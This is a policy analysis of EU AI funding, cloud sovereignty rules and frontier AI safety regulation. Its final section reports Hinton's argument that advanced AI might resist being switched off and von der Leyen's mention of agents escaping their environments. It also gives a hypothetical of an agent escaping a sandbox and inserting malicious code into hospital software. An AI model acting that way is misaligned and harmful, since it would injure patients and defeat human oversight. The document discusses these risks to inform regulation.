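The €50 billion for the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund is an aim. Virkkunen announced the figure in the European Parliament in Strasbourg, according to Blick's *L'UE veut un fonds souverain de 50 milliards pour l'IA* (2026). She called it a "sufficient starting point", and Macron backs it. But the European Commission's press release that day, *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*, gives no size for the fund, and the Quantum Act, the proposed law that would create the fund's legal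 basis, sets no fixed budget for it.

The Commission wants each euro of EU money to attract up to six euros of private investment. National governments could also contribute. Reports differ on the European Investment Bank's role. Politico listed it among the partners whose public money would draw in private investors, while the Financial Times reported that it could offer expertise without taking on investment risk. If the bank takes no risk, other public bodies will have to take on more.

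An independent manager would choose the new fund's investments, to keep politicians out of the decisions. The EU already does this with the €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Swedish private equity firm EQT manages. This reduces the danger that governments will prop up weak national favourites. But a manager looking for good returns may also pass over companies that matter for Europe's independence and have poor commercial prospects. The Commission has not yet explained how the manager should weigh returns against independence.

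**Technologies.** AI companies would have to compete for the money with companies in other fields. Virkkunen said the fund would cover every technology the EU considers critical, and the similarly broad Scaleup Europe Fund started with ICEYE, a Finnish satellite company. The Quantum Act's wording is narrower and refers to equity financing for "strategic quantum companies and projects". But EUbusiness' *EU proposes sovereign tech equity fund in boost for quantum research* (2026) reported that the fund should also help pay for the measures in the Commission's June technology package, which includes the Cloud and AI Development Act. Ministers and Parliament may want to state in law that the fund can invest in AI.

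The fund still has to get through several steps:

1. The Commission presents the details, which it plans to do at Alden Biesen in February 2027.
2. Ministers and Parliament agree on the Quantum Act.
3. All 27 governments agree on the 2028–2034 budget, and Parliament consents.
4. The Commission, the EIB and national governments set up the fund and appoint a manager.
5. The manager raises private money and starts investing, by 2028 if everything goes to plan.

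A single government could block the third step but not normally the second.

### How much public money €500 billion would need

The amount of EU money needed to reach €500 billion depends mainly on how much private money each public euro attracts. The Scaleup Europe Fund is a useful comparison because it also buys stakes in technology companies. The European Innovation Council put up €1 billion of the fund's planned €5 billion, according to PE Insights' *EU launches €5bn fund to back European scale-ups*. At that ratio, €500 billion would need €100 billion from the EU.

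The EU's largest attempt to attract private money, the European Fund for Strategic Investments (or Juncker Plan), produced a much lower figure of about €15 in total investment for every public euro. It began in 2015 with €21 billion in EU guarantees and EIB money, which an extension adopted in December 2017 raised to €33.5 billion. By mid-2020 the Commission counted €514 billion of investment, roughly the amount von der Leyen is asking for now.

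| Ratio taken from | Total investment per public euro | Public money needed for €500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Juncker Plan, as the Commission counted it | €15 | €33 billion |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, as planned | €7 | €71 billion |
| Scaleup Europe Fund, as planned | €5 | €100 billion |

The Juncker Plan is a poor model for AI because it mostly supported loans. Most borrowers repay, so a small guarantee can cover a lot of lending. Young technology companies fail far more often, so private investors will want the public to share more of the risk. Even the Scaleup Europe ratio may overstate the private share, because some of the fund's other investors are public. Denmark's state investment fund, for example, was among those in talks to join.

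€70–100 billion is therefore more realistic than €33 billion, and the figure could be higher. National governments could pay part of it, as they are supposed to for the gigafactories.

### Do these ratios mean anything?

Critics object that a ratio of private to public money includes private money that would have been spent anyway. If the EU puts €10 million into a data centre and a company puts in €90 million, the official ratio is nine to one. But if the company would have built the data centre without EU money, the EU attracted no investment and saved the company €10 million. In 2019 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's spending watchdog, found that the Commission had overstated the Juncker Plan's results, partly because some projects would have gone ahead without it.

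Another problem is that the EU sets targets for money it does not control. Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, went through several earlier targets:

- **AI investment.** In 2018 the Commission aimed for €20 billion a year of public and private money. The Commission's own monitoring service put the 2019 total at €7.9–9 billion, less than half of that.
- **Chips.** The 2022 Chips Act was supposed to mobilise about €86 billion, but the EU directly managed only about 5% of it. Intel abandoned a German factory for which Berlin had promised almost €9.9 billion.

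The chips case also shows that raising the money does not guarantee the intended result. The Commission credits the act with €80 billion of investment, close to the target, but expects Europe's share of the world chip market to reach only 11.7% in 2030, up from 9.8% in 2022 and far below the 20% goal.

Gupta found that the EU got better results when it bought something itself or guaranteed a market for it, as with EuroHPC's supercomputers. The gigafactories partly follow that approach, since governments would promise to buy computing time. The equity fund does not, and Gupta expects it to be smaller and arrive later than announced.

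The Commission justifies such ratios by arguing that the EU cannot pay for everything, so it should spend where its money brings in other investors. A Commission official called public money "a catalyst to crowd in private capital". Public money can have this effect. For example, a pension fund with €200 million to invest may not want to lead a €1 billion funding round, but it might join one if a public fund has already committed €500 million.

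Some evidence suggests that investors are interested. In November, 14 institutions, including ABN AMRO and Santander, said they intended to put more than €8 billion into growing European companies, alongside about €2 billion from seven governments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026). But these are intentions, and the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund alone would need about €43 billion of private money at its planned ratio, around five times the institutions' €8 billion.

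The Commission's case is reasonable for a single fund, where anyone can check who paid in. It is much weaker for the whole €500 billion, because the EU could reach that total by counting data centres that companies were already going to build.

### The European Competitiveness Fund

Most new EU money for AI would come from the European Competitiveness Fund. Despite its name, it is a spending programme, not an investment fund like the one in the Quantum Act. It would combine 14 existing EU programmes under one set of rules. The Commission proposed €234.3 billion for it over seven years.

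AI would get only part of the fund. The Commission set aside more than half for defence, security and space, and a little over €50 billion for digital technology, which also includes chips, cloud services and cybersecurity. If all the digital money were used to attract private investors at six to one, it would support about €350 billion of investment. But much of it will go on research, grants and computing time, where such ratios do not apply.

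Parliament wants to increase the fund, while Costa wants to cut it. On 10 November, the European Parliament's press service announced that its industry committee had voted 61 to 13 for €264.35 billion (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back €30b budget increase*, 2026). Eleven days later, Costa proposed a smaller EU budget, and Parliament objected that it took €22 billion from the fund (The Brussels Times, *EU Parliament leader warns bloc risking cohesion with deep budget cuts*, 2026).

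That would be a cut of about a tenth. The exact amount left is uncertain, because the Commission's €234.3 billion allows for future inflation and the €22 billion may not. Costa would cut the wider budget heading for competitiveness, prosperity and security by about 16%, so the fund seems to lose a smaller share than some of the other programmes under that heading. If the digital part also shrank by a tenth, it would lose about €5 billion, more than the €4 billion the gigafactories need for their expansion.

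Costa's plan would still increase spending on competitiveness by 120% compared with the 2021–2027 budget, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026).

### How the EU agrees on its budget

The leaders are negotiating a package, which the EU then has to turn into several legal texts. The rules for each text differ:

| Text | What it settles | Who must agree |
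|---|---|---|
| Long-term budget | Spending limits for each area over seven years | Every government, and a majority of all members of Parliament |
| Decision on the EU's revenue | National contributions, new taxes and levies, and borrowing limits | Every government, followed by approval in each country; Parliament only gives an opinion |
| Laws for individual programmes, such as the Competitiveness Fund | How the EU may spend the money | A qualified majority of ministers, and Parliament |

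In practice the leaders settle the total, the main amounts and the most sensitive conditions together. Their ministers then adopt the texts.

Parliament can reject the long-term budget, and in 2020 it used that leverage to win an extra €16 billion for its priorities after the leaders had reached a deal. This time it wants more for both technology and regional development. Its president, Roberta Metsola, warned the leaders on 26 November that majorities in Parliament can be hard to reach.

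### Who wants what

The Commission proposed a budget of nearly €2 trillion in July 2025. A smaller compromise from the Irish presidency failed in October 2026. On 21 November, Costa proposed about €1.78 trillion, €204 billion less than the Commission, according to the European Council's *Multiannual Financial Framework* (2026).

| Group | What it wants | What this could mean for AI money |
|---|---|---|
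| Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden | A smaller budget; Germany and Finland want competitiveness and defence to come first | A larger share of a smaller total |
| The 17 "Friends of Cohesion", including Italy, Poland, Romania and Spain | Protection for farm subsidies and regional funds | Less, unless the total grows |
| France | No further cuts to investment in industry | More, if other countries accept the cost |

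AI has supporters in all three groups, and hardly any leader argues that the EU should spend less on it, but they disagree about what to give up in return. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, is in the group that wants a smaller budget, yet he complained that Costa's cuts to competitiveness and defence went too far. Meloni said Italy could not accept a deal that left it paying in more and getting less back.

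The EU could avoid this choice by finding money elsewhere. Macron has called for joint EU borrowing to invest in technology, but the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, rejects new debt. Costa proposed five new sources of revenue, including a tax on digital services. These would let the EU spend more while keeping national contributions close to their current level.

Large American technology companies would pay part of that tax, helping to fund European alternatives to their own products. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, warned of a backlash from Washington. Micheál Martin of Ireland, where several of these companies have their European headquarters, said the tax would harm competitiveness. Any government can block new EU revenue, so their objections could stop the tax.

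### What the November summit settled

Leaders settled nothing on the budget at the summit. Costa spent 26 November meeting them in small groups, including one session with the seven countries that want a smaller budget and another with the Friends of Cohesion. Denmark, Sweden, Belgium and Austria stayed away from some of the later sessions. The talks ended in the early hours of 27 November, and Costa called off the rest of the second day.

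A dispute over financing Ukraine made a budget deal harder. The Commission wants to lend Ukraine up to €45 billion in 2027, on top of the earlier €90 billion loan. Merz said Germany would support the EU budget only if all 27 countries helped to finance Ukraine. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia want to stay out. Costa said afterwards that 24 countries backed the loan, including Bulgaria, which would help only with the non-military part.

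The EU's AI money now depends partly on whether Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia will help pay for a loan unrelated to AI. The EU's share of the new equity fund, about €7 billion, would be only 0.4% of Costa's proposed budget. No government is likely to reject a budget because of the fund, but the fund cannot go ahead on the planned scale until governments agree on the rest of the budget.

The leaders will try again in Brussels on 17 and 18 December. Costa wants a deal by the end of the year, and Merz has said the meeting could run over. Macron has the same end-of-year deadline, because France elects a new president on 18 April and 2 May 2027. Meloni and Jetten said they did not feel bound by the deadline, which makes it less useful for forcing a compromise.

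If the leaders don't agree on the budget by the end of 2026, the talks could run into the second half of 2027, when Macron's successor would negotiate for France. Leaders agreed on the 2021–2027 budget in July 2020, but the law for the EU's main digital spending programme passed only in April 2021, nine months later and four months after the budget had begun. At the same pace, a deal in December 2026 would allow the new programmes to start on time in January 2028, while a deal in October 2027 would delay them until the summer of 2028.

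If the EU has no new long-term budget by the end of 2027, the treaties extend that year's spending limits until it adopts one, so it would still have money to spend. But this would prolong a budget that governments designed in 2020, before the current AI boom. It would not create the Competitiveness Fund or supply the expected EU money for the equity fund, and it would delay the expansion money for the gigafactories.

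## Dependence on American and Chinese technology

Even a well-funded European AI company today would probably train its models on American chips and sell them through an American cloud service. The Commission's main legal response is the Cloud and AI Development Act, a draft law that would make public bodies check where their cloud provider is based and, for sensitive work, who controls it. Ministers and Parliament are still working on the draft, and governments disagree about how strongly to favour European suppliers.

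### How dependent Europe is

Cloud computing lets customers rent computing power, storage and programs over the internet. Three companies from outside the EU, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control more than 70% of the European market, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since.

European providers may still have grown, because the market was growing fast. If it tripled over those five years, their sales would have risen by about half. But their American rivals grew much faster and could spread the cost of new services over far more customers.

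American companies dominate almost every major category of software, according to a study for the European Parliament's industry committee cited in European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). SAP, a German maker of business software, is the best-known exception.

| Layer | Foreign share | Main foreign suppliers | Likely effect of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nearly all | Nvidia and AMD, which rely on factories in Taiwan | Installed chips keep working, but data centres cannot expand |
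| Cloud services | About 85%, including over 70% from three companies | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Services stop, possibly within hours |
| Software | Most of it, in almost every major category | Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce | Online programs stop; installed ones miss security updates |
| Frontier models (the most capable available) | 94 of 96 notable models in 2025: 59 American, 35 Chinese | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Online access stops; downloaded models keep working |

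The last row, from Snabe's blueprint, counts models, not customers, so it shows where developers build AI rather than which AI Europeans use.

Europe depends on China more for raw materials than for cloud services. China refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths, which manufacturers use in chips and electronics. Von der Leyen has said that the €500 billion she wants for technology would partly fund the mining of rare minerals for chips, NewsIreland.EU reported.

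American and Taiwanese chip companies also depend on Europe, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. That gives European governments some leverage in a long dispute, but it would not help a hospital whose cloud service stopped overnight.

### Why it became urgent in 2026

During the two-week American cut-off in June 2026, European customers who used Anthropic's most powerful models over the internet had to switch to another model or wait. Keeping their data on European servers would not have helped, because Anthropic controlled access to the models.

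The worry continued after access returned. In late November, NewsIreland.EU reported that the EU feared being locked out as President Trump restricted foreign access to advanced models and China proposed export controls. The report does not specify which goods the Chinese controls would cover. Controls on minerals would raise the cost of making chips, while controls on AI models would affect European companies that use Chinese models. A company that had already downloaded a Chinese model could keep running it but might not get the next version.

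A private supplier can also cause disruption. In October SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, throttled Ukraine's drones. Carolan noted before the Dublin meeting that President Zelenskyy had said this left civilians more exposed to Russian attack. Finding a replacement can take years even when the need is obvious. A planned European alternative to SpaceX's Starlink satellite network is not due until 2029.

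### What the Cloud and AI Development Act would do

One part of the draft law aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Countries where companies are building data centres would have to set aside at least one zone for them, and authorities there would have to decide on permits within 12 months. The Commission could also give some projects "strategic" status. None of the criteria for that status requires European ownership, so this part could increase computing power in Europe without reducing its dependence on American companies.

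For frontier models, the Commission could recognise priority projects involving at least three EU countries. Those countries would pool computing time, and the EU would contribute at least as much if it had enough capacity.

The more disputed part covers public purchasing. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out four levels of assurance rather than a single definition of a European provider, and each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The description of level 4 comes from Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*.

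| Level | Main requirements | Who checks | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company established in the EU, with its servers and customer data there | The provider, then a national authority | Yes |
| 2 | Staff and technical support in the EU; safeguards against foreign access and disruption | An independent auditor, then a national authority | Yes, with those safeguards |
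| 3 | Staff who are EU citizens; no foreign control | The same | Only if the Commission approves the United States |
| 4 | Full transparency and control of the supply chain; no foreign interference | The same | No |

"Control" means decisive influence over a company, so a European provider with American minority shareholders could still reach level 3.

Chinese-owned providers would probably fail even level 1. This level requires a foreign-owned provider to show that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before those flaws are known to have been exploited. A 2021 Chinese rule requires companies to report new flaws to the government within two days.

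The Commission could open level 3 to companies from approved countries. To be approved, a country must have data protection that the EU considers adequate, give EU providers equal access to its public contracts, and have no measures that could force a provider to disrupt its service. The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom while preparing the law, so they are plausible candidates. The United States would struggle to qualify because American sanctions can force companies to stop serving particular customers.

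Public bodies would need at least a level 1 service for ordinary work. They would need level 2, 3 or 4 for activities that their government considers important to public order, which could include policing, defence and parts of healthcare. Governments would have to review these activities every two years, and the Commission could overrule them if it thought they had chosen the wrong level.

Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) estimates that about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1. The think tank expects the law to preserve the status quo, partly because American cloud companies could still qualify for level 2. It also criticises the assessment for leaving out hardware, which means a level 4 service could run entirely on American chips.

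The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, objects for the opposite reason in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). Both criticisms have some basis. The law would shut most foreign-owned providers out of levels 3 and 4 however good their security was, but it would leave most public work open to them.

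### When the rules could apply

Parliament's researchers still listed the act as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026. A week earlier, members of Parliament said it should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

If the EU institutions meet their target of a deal in late 2027 and the law enters into force in early 2028, the purchasing rules would apply from early 2029. Public bodies that had to change provider would then have up to 12 months to switch, so some could still be switching in early 2030.

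The purchasing rules could also leave public bodies with few services to choose from at first. National authorities would have to approve most services before public bodies could buy them, but governments would have until the day the rules apply to name those authorities. An approval could take 120 days even without objections, so the shortage would last several months if a government waited until the deadline.

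### An example: a hospital authority buys a cloud service

Suppose a regional hospital authority wants to store patient records in the cloud and use a new AI tool that reads scans. Under the draft law, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The national government decides that running hospital records contributes to public order and sets level 2 as the minimum.
2. The authority asks for bids from providers with level 2 or higher, which it can look up in a public EU register.
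3. It rejects bids from providers without the required level, even if they are cheaper.
4. It scores the remaining bids on price and quality. Because the AI tool is innovative, the quality score must include the bidder's contribution to Europe's cloud and AI industry.

The authority gives 60 points for price, 35 for general quality and 5 for the European contribution. The cheapest eligible bid gets all 60 price points, and the others get proportionally fewer.

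| Bidder | Level | Price | Points for price | General quality | European contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-owned provider | 2 | €10 million | 60 | 28 | 1 | 89 |
| Large European provider | 3 | €11 million | 54.5 | 28 | 5 | 87.5 |
| Small European provider | 1 | €8 million | Not eligible | – | – | – |
| Chinese-owned provider | None | €7 million | Not eligible | – | – | – |

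The American-owned provider wins. The large European one could have won by bidding €10.5 million, because its four-point advantage for European contribution makes up for a price difference of about 7%.

But that result could be challenged in court. The draft requires the European criterion to be "ancillary and not decisive in the award of the contract". At €10.5 million, the European provider would win only because of that criterion, so the American one could argue that the award was illegal. Ministers and Parliament would do well to clarify this requirement, since any criterion that carries points can decide a close contest.

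The government's choice of level matters more than the five points. At level 1, the small European provider could win with its €8 million bid. At level 3, the American-owned provider would drop out and the authority would pay €11 million. Higher security requirements can hurt small European companies as well as foreign ones, because providers must pay for the audit that levels 2 to 4 require.

The authority could avoid the rules if no reasonable alternative existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if following them would cost disproportionately more. The article on purchasing gives no figure for "disproportionate". A generous reading would let many public bodies stay with their current provider.

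### What governments and companies want

After the Dublin meeting, Macron wrote that European AI companies should have access to computing power, capital and customers within Europe, Xinhua reported. The gigafactories are meant to help with computing power and the new equity fund with capital. Public bodies could become customers by buying from these companies, which may matter most to a company that already has a good product.

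Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, chaired the Tech Creators summit in Paris on 2 December. It brought together European leaders and eight companies: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. The aim was to scale up European technology and launch concrete projects, according to *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026), a notice from the French president's office. The office also announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research on sovereign AI, and a "Paris call" for European leadership in technology and industry.

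The eight companies pledged to speed up AI development in Europe with projects that could generate up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). That would be about 0.8% of the EU's economic output, which is so much for eight companies' projects that the figure is better read as an ambition than a forecast. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported that Macron again called for more public and private investment in AI. The summit could not commit the EU to spending money or buying European products.

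EconoTimes did not report what Arthur Mensch of Mistral told the leaders in Dublin. Mistral and several other companies at the Paris summit would be among those to benefit most if European governments bought more European AI.

Ireland is more cautious because large American technology companies have made it their European base. In 2025 its AI minister, Niamh Smyth, said Europe could shape its digital future "on our own terms, while remaining open to international cooperation" and to trusted partners. The June 2026 cut-off has since made it harder to say which partners Europe can trust, but the Irish government still argues that a more resilient Europe must not shut out international partners.

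Germany has reasons to support either side. BMW, SAP and Siemens are German, and SAP could gain customers from a preference for European software. But German exporters would have a lot to lose if the United States retaliated with tariffs. Purchasing rules may suit Merz better than large subsidies, because he opposes joint borrowing and the rules would add little to EU spending. But they carry the same risk of an American backlash that Luxembourg sees in the digital tax.

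### Would favouring European suppliers build capacity?

Guaranteed customers can help a company grow. A cloud provider with a five-year government contract can borrow more cheaply to build its next data centre, and can then offer better services to private customers.

The proposed rules would probably have a small effect on the whole cloud market. If public bodies account for 20% of European cloud spending, and the 30% of their activities above level 1 account for 30% of that spending, only 6% of the market would require level 2 or higher. Even if European providers won all of those contracts, their market share would rise from 15% to only about 20%. In practice they would win fewer, because American-owned providers could still compete at level 2.

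Higher costs are the main drawback. If a European service costs 10% more, a public body with a fixed budget can buy about 9% less of it. The body may also have to wait for features that American services already offer. The law firm Eubelius notes in *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* that the act would also add to an already complex patchwork of EU purchasing rules. Small towns with few lawyers would struggle most with this.

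Private companies would mostly avoid these costs, because the purchasing rules cover only public bodies. A factory could keep its American cloud provider, so the rules should do little to slow the spread of AI in industry. But the Commission could later require private companies in critical sectors, such as energy or banking, to assess their cloud services and reduce the risks.

### Would openness leave Europe exposed?

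Paying more for a European provider is a form of insurance. In the hospital example, it would cost an extra €1 million over the contract. If a two-week cut-off would cause €20 million of damage, this is worth paying when the chance of such a cut-off during the contract is above 5%. After June 2026, a government could reasonably believe the chance is that high. For a website where residents book tennis courts, the damage might be only €50,000, so paying €1 million to avoid it would make no sense.

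This supports the Commission's idea of different levels for different activities, but not necessarily its choice to put so many of them at level 1. A two-week outage at a tax office or welfare agency could cause serious harm, whether or not the government classes the agency's work as important to public order.

The protection is also incomplete. A European cloud provider could keep its existing American chips running during a cut-off but could not easily replace them. The four levels apply to cloud services. For AI systems, the draft mainly adds the small European criterion in scoring. If Washington cut off access to a frontier model again, a public body would still need another model good enough for the job.

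Keeping a backup can be cheaper than switching providers entirely. The hospital authority could stay with the American-owned provider, keep a current copy of its records with a European one, and practise moving its most urgent services there. The draft only asks governments to consider using several providers, while Open Future wants that to be the default. Open Future's recommendation would give Ireland much of the openness it wants and let hospitals keep working during a cut-off. Using several providers would cost more than relying on one, but most public bodies would need a full backup for only a few essential services.

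## AI safety, international rules and the effect on work

The EU has binding safety rules for companies that make the most capable AI models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. But the EU cannot slow the development of these models without the United States and China, where companies build nearly all of them. On jobs, Costa wants AI to be a central theme of a Social Summit in 2027, although the best European studies have so far found that AI has had little effect on employment.

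### Hinton's warning in Dublin

Geoffrey Hinton warned in Dublin that humanity could be "toast" if it cannot control AI (Burne, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*). In April he had told a conference in Geneva that it was unclear whether people could live alongside superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He also called for strict regulation at the conference, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026).

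Since leaving Google, Hinton has argued in many interviews that a system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it has more control over its surroundings and nobody switches it off. A system much more intelligent than its makers might therefore try to gain control and avoid being stopped, even though nobody asked it to. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, has long called such fears exaggerated. Leaders can support safety tests without deciding who is right, because a model that helps criminals attack hospitals is dangerous even if it always obeys its user.

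Costa called for oversight and international cooperation, the subject he linked to February 2027, but judging by Xinhua's report, he did not propose a new law or institution. Two months earlier, von der Leyen had put forward the most specific idea under discussion.

### Von der Leyen's call to "pace the frontier"

On 16 September von der Leyen gave her State of the Union address, a yearly speech to the European Parliament about the Commission's priorities. The EU treaties do not require the speech (EPRS, the Parliament's research service, 2026), and promises in it have no legal force. She said she would invite the main AI developers to discuss how to "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026).

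Von der Leyen had two main worries. One was that advanced models could make hacking possible "on a level we never thought possible". The other was "self-recursive" models, which help to build their more capable successors. Soares and Jahangir (2026) reported in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* that she pointed to recent cases in which AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. Developers had also raised concerns after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

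The phrase "pace the frontier" came from the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had used it in an essay four days before the speech. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, he urged rival developers to improve their models more slowly and to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him the same day. Von der Leyen argued that if the technology's developers were clear about the need to slow down, "then we should be too".

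She did not give a date for the meeting or name the companies. The European Commission's list of initiatives from the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), includes the meeting but no law on pacing. There was no sign of a draft law by 6 December.

The closest thing to a follow-up came on 22 September, when the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). This demand is more concrete than pacing, but it would not necessarily slow releases, since a model could pass every test and still appear three months after the previous model.

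### What pacing could mean in practice

Pacing could take at least three forms, and von der Leyen did not choose between them.

**Limits on training.** Developers could agree to increase the computing power behind their largest models more slowly. Suppose they now quadruple it each year and agree to only double it. After two years, the largest model would use 4 times today's computing power instead of 16 times, and reaching 16 times would take four years, a delay of two years. But developers also find ways to get more out of the same chips. If better methods double the value of each chip-hour every year, effective computing power would grow fourfold a year under the limit and eightfold without it. Developers would then need three years to reach the level they would otherwise reach in two, so the limit would delay them by only one year.

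Developers could promise to release a model only after independent evaluators had tested it. This would be the easiest commitment to combine with EU law, which already requires tests. But a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so these tests could miss the self-improvement that worries von der Leyen. Evaluators working inside the company, as Amodei suggests, would be more likely to notice it.

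**Agreed intervals.** Developers could wait a fixed time, such as six months, between one generation of models and the next. Outsiders could easily check release dates, but not whether a company had kept training in the meantime. A developer that stayed out of the agreement could use the wait to catch up.

All three forms might break competition law if rival companies agreed on them. The EU treaties ban agreements between companies that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", with exceptions for those that bring enough benefit to consumers. Amodei wants an exemption from the equivalent American rules.

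The Commission enforces the European rules itself, so it could tell developers which safety agreements it considers lawful, without waiting for a new law. This is probably the most direct help it could offer. An agreement to share test results would be fairly easy to justify, but one on release dates would be harder because companies could also use it to avoid competing on price.

### Supporters and critics

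The main argument for pacing is that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. If one developer spends an extra six months on safety, its customers and investors may go to a rival that does not. A common rule would let all developers be careful at the same time.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, replied that competition already gives developers an incentive to build safely. This is true of faults that customers notice, such as an assistant that deletes their files. It is much less convincing when the victim is not the developer's customer, as is often the case when criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital.

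American officials object that slowing AI development could give China an advantage. This objection is strong if only American companies slow down, but weaker if China does too. A deal with China would need a way to check that both sides were complying, and nobody has yet shown that such checks would work.

Some European critics were uneasy that von der Leyen had taken the idea from a company her staff supervise. Cori Crider, head of the Future of Tech Institute, said she was not thrilled to hear Amodei's rhetoric "being copied almost wholesale". They have good reason to be uneasy, because companies that are ahead when everyone slows down stay ahead. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after working with the industry to loosen EU rules.

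Others welcomed the speech but wanted more. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, called her unusually direct about the risks. He said Brussels still lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and had not settled what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control. Nicole Lemke of interface, a think tank, warned that Europe needs enough technical expertise of its own to evaluate advanced models.

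Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could go rogue. Two members of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act responded, according to LaCasse in *Frontier AI curbs, children's social media restrictions among priorities*. Michael McNamara said the EU "has already legislated for exactly this scenario", and Brando Benifei said it must now enforce those rules fully. They are right that the act covers dangerous models, but it controls how developers manage risk and does not let the Commission set the speed of AI progress.

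### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

The AI Act sets special duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would do that many in about a month. Many companies can now afford this, so the rules cover more than the two or three best-known developers.

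The makers of these models must:

- tell the Commission within two weeks that a model has reached the threshold
- test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce risks that could affect the whole EU
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack

A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI, Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they obey the law.

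The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises these companies. It can demand documents and test models, either directly or through outside experts it appoints. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw its model. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

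The Digital Omnibus, which amended the act in July 2026, left these duties and powers in place. It mainly postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. The National Law Review reported the new dates when the amendment entered into force.

| Date | What applies | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on some uses, such as reading workers' emotions | None |
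| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of new general-purpose models | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce these duties and impose fines | None |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child abuse material | Added |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | None |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Postponed from August 2026 |
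| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts | Postponed from August 2027 |

The extra time for older models matters little because developers replace their best models every few months. Nearly all of today's leading models came out after August 2025 and must already comply. Vranken's criticism therefore applies to employers and banks that use AI, which have more time to prepare, but not to the duties of frontier developers.

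A larger gap is that the act does not apply to research and testing before a company puts a model on the market. If a company used an unreleased model to speed up its own research, the Commission would have little power over that model until the company offered it, or a product built on it, in Europe.

### An example: malicious code in hospital software

Suppose an American company sells a frontier model in Europe, and a Spanish software firm uses it as an agent to write code. The agent escapes its closed test environment and puts malicious code into an update. The update shuts down patient records at several hospitals, and some patients are seriously harmed because doctors cannot see which medicines those patients take.

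1. **Before the release.** The American company should already have tested whether its model could attack computer systems or escape its limits. Under the code, it also gives the AI Office a report on these risks by the time the model goes on sale.
2. **The company learns of the incident.** It checks whether the incident is serious. The act counts deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm to patients is enough.
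3. **The first report.** The code allows 15 days for serious harm to health, 10 for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure. The company would be wise to report within two days, because it will not yet know how lasting the damage is.
4. **Updates.** Until it has solved the problem, the company sends a new report at least every four weeks. It sends a final one within 60 days of solving it.
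5. **The investigation.** The AI Office asks for test results and records of what the model did. The Commission can fine the company for refusing or for giving misleading answers. If the documents are not enough, the office can demand access to the model.
6. **Corrective measures.** The Commission can ask the company to fix the model. If the danger remains, it can restrict the model or take it off the European market.
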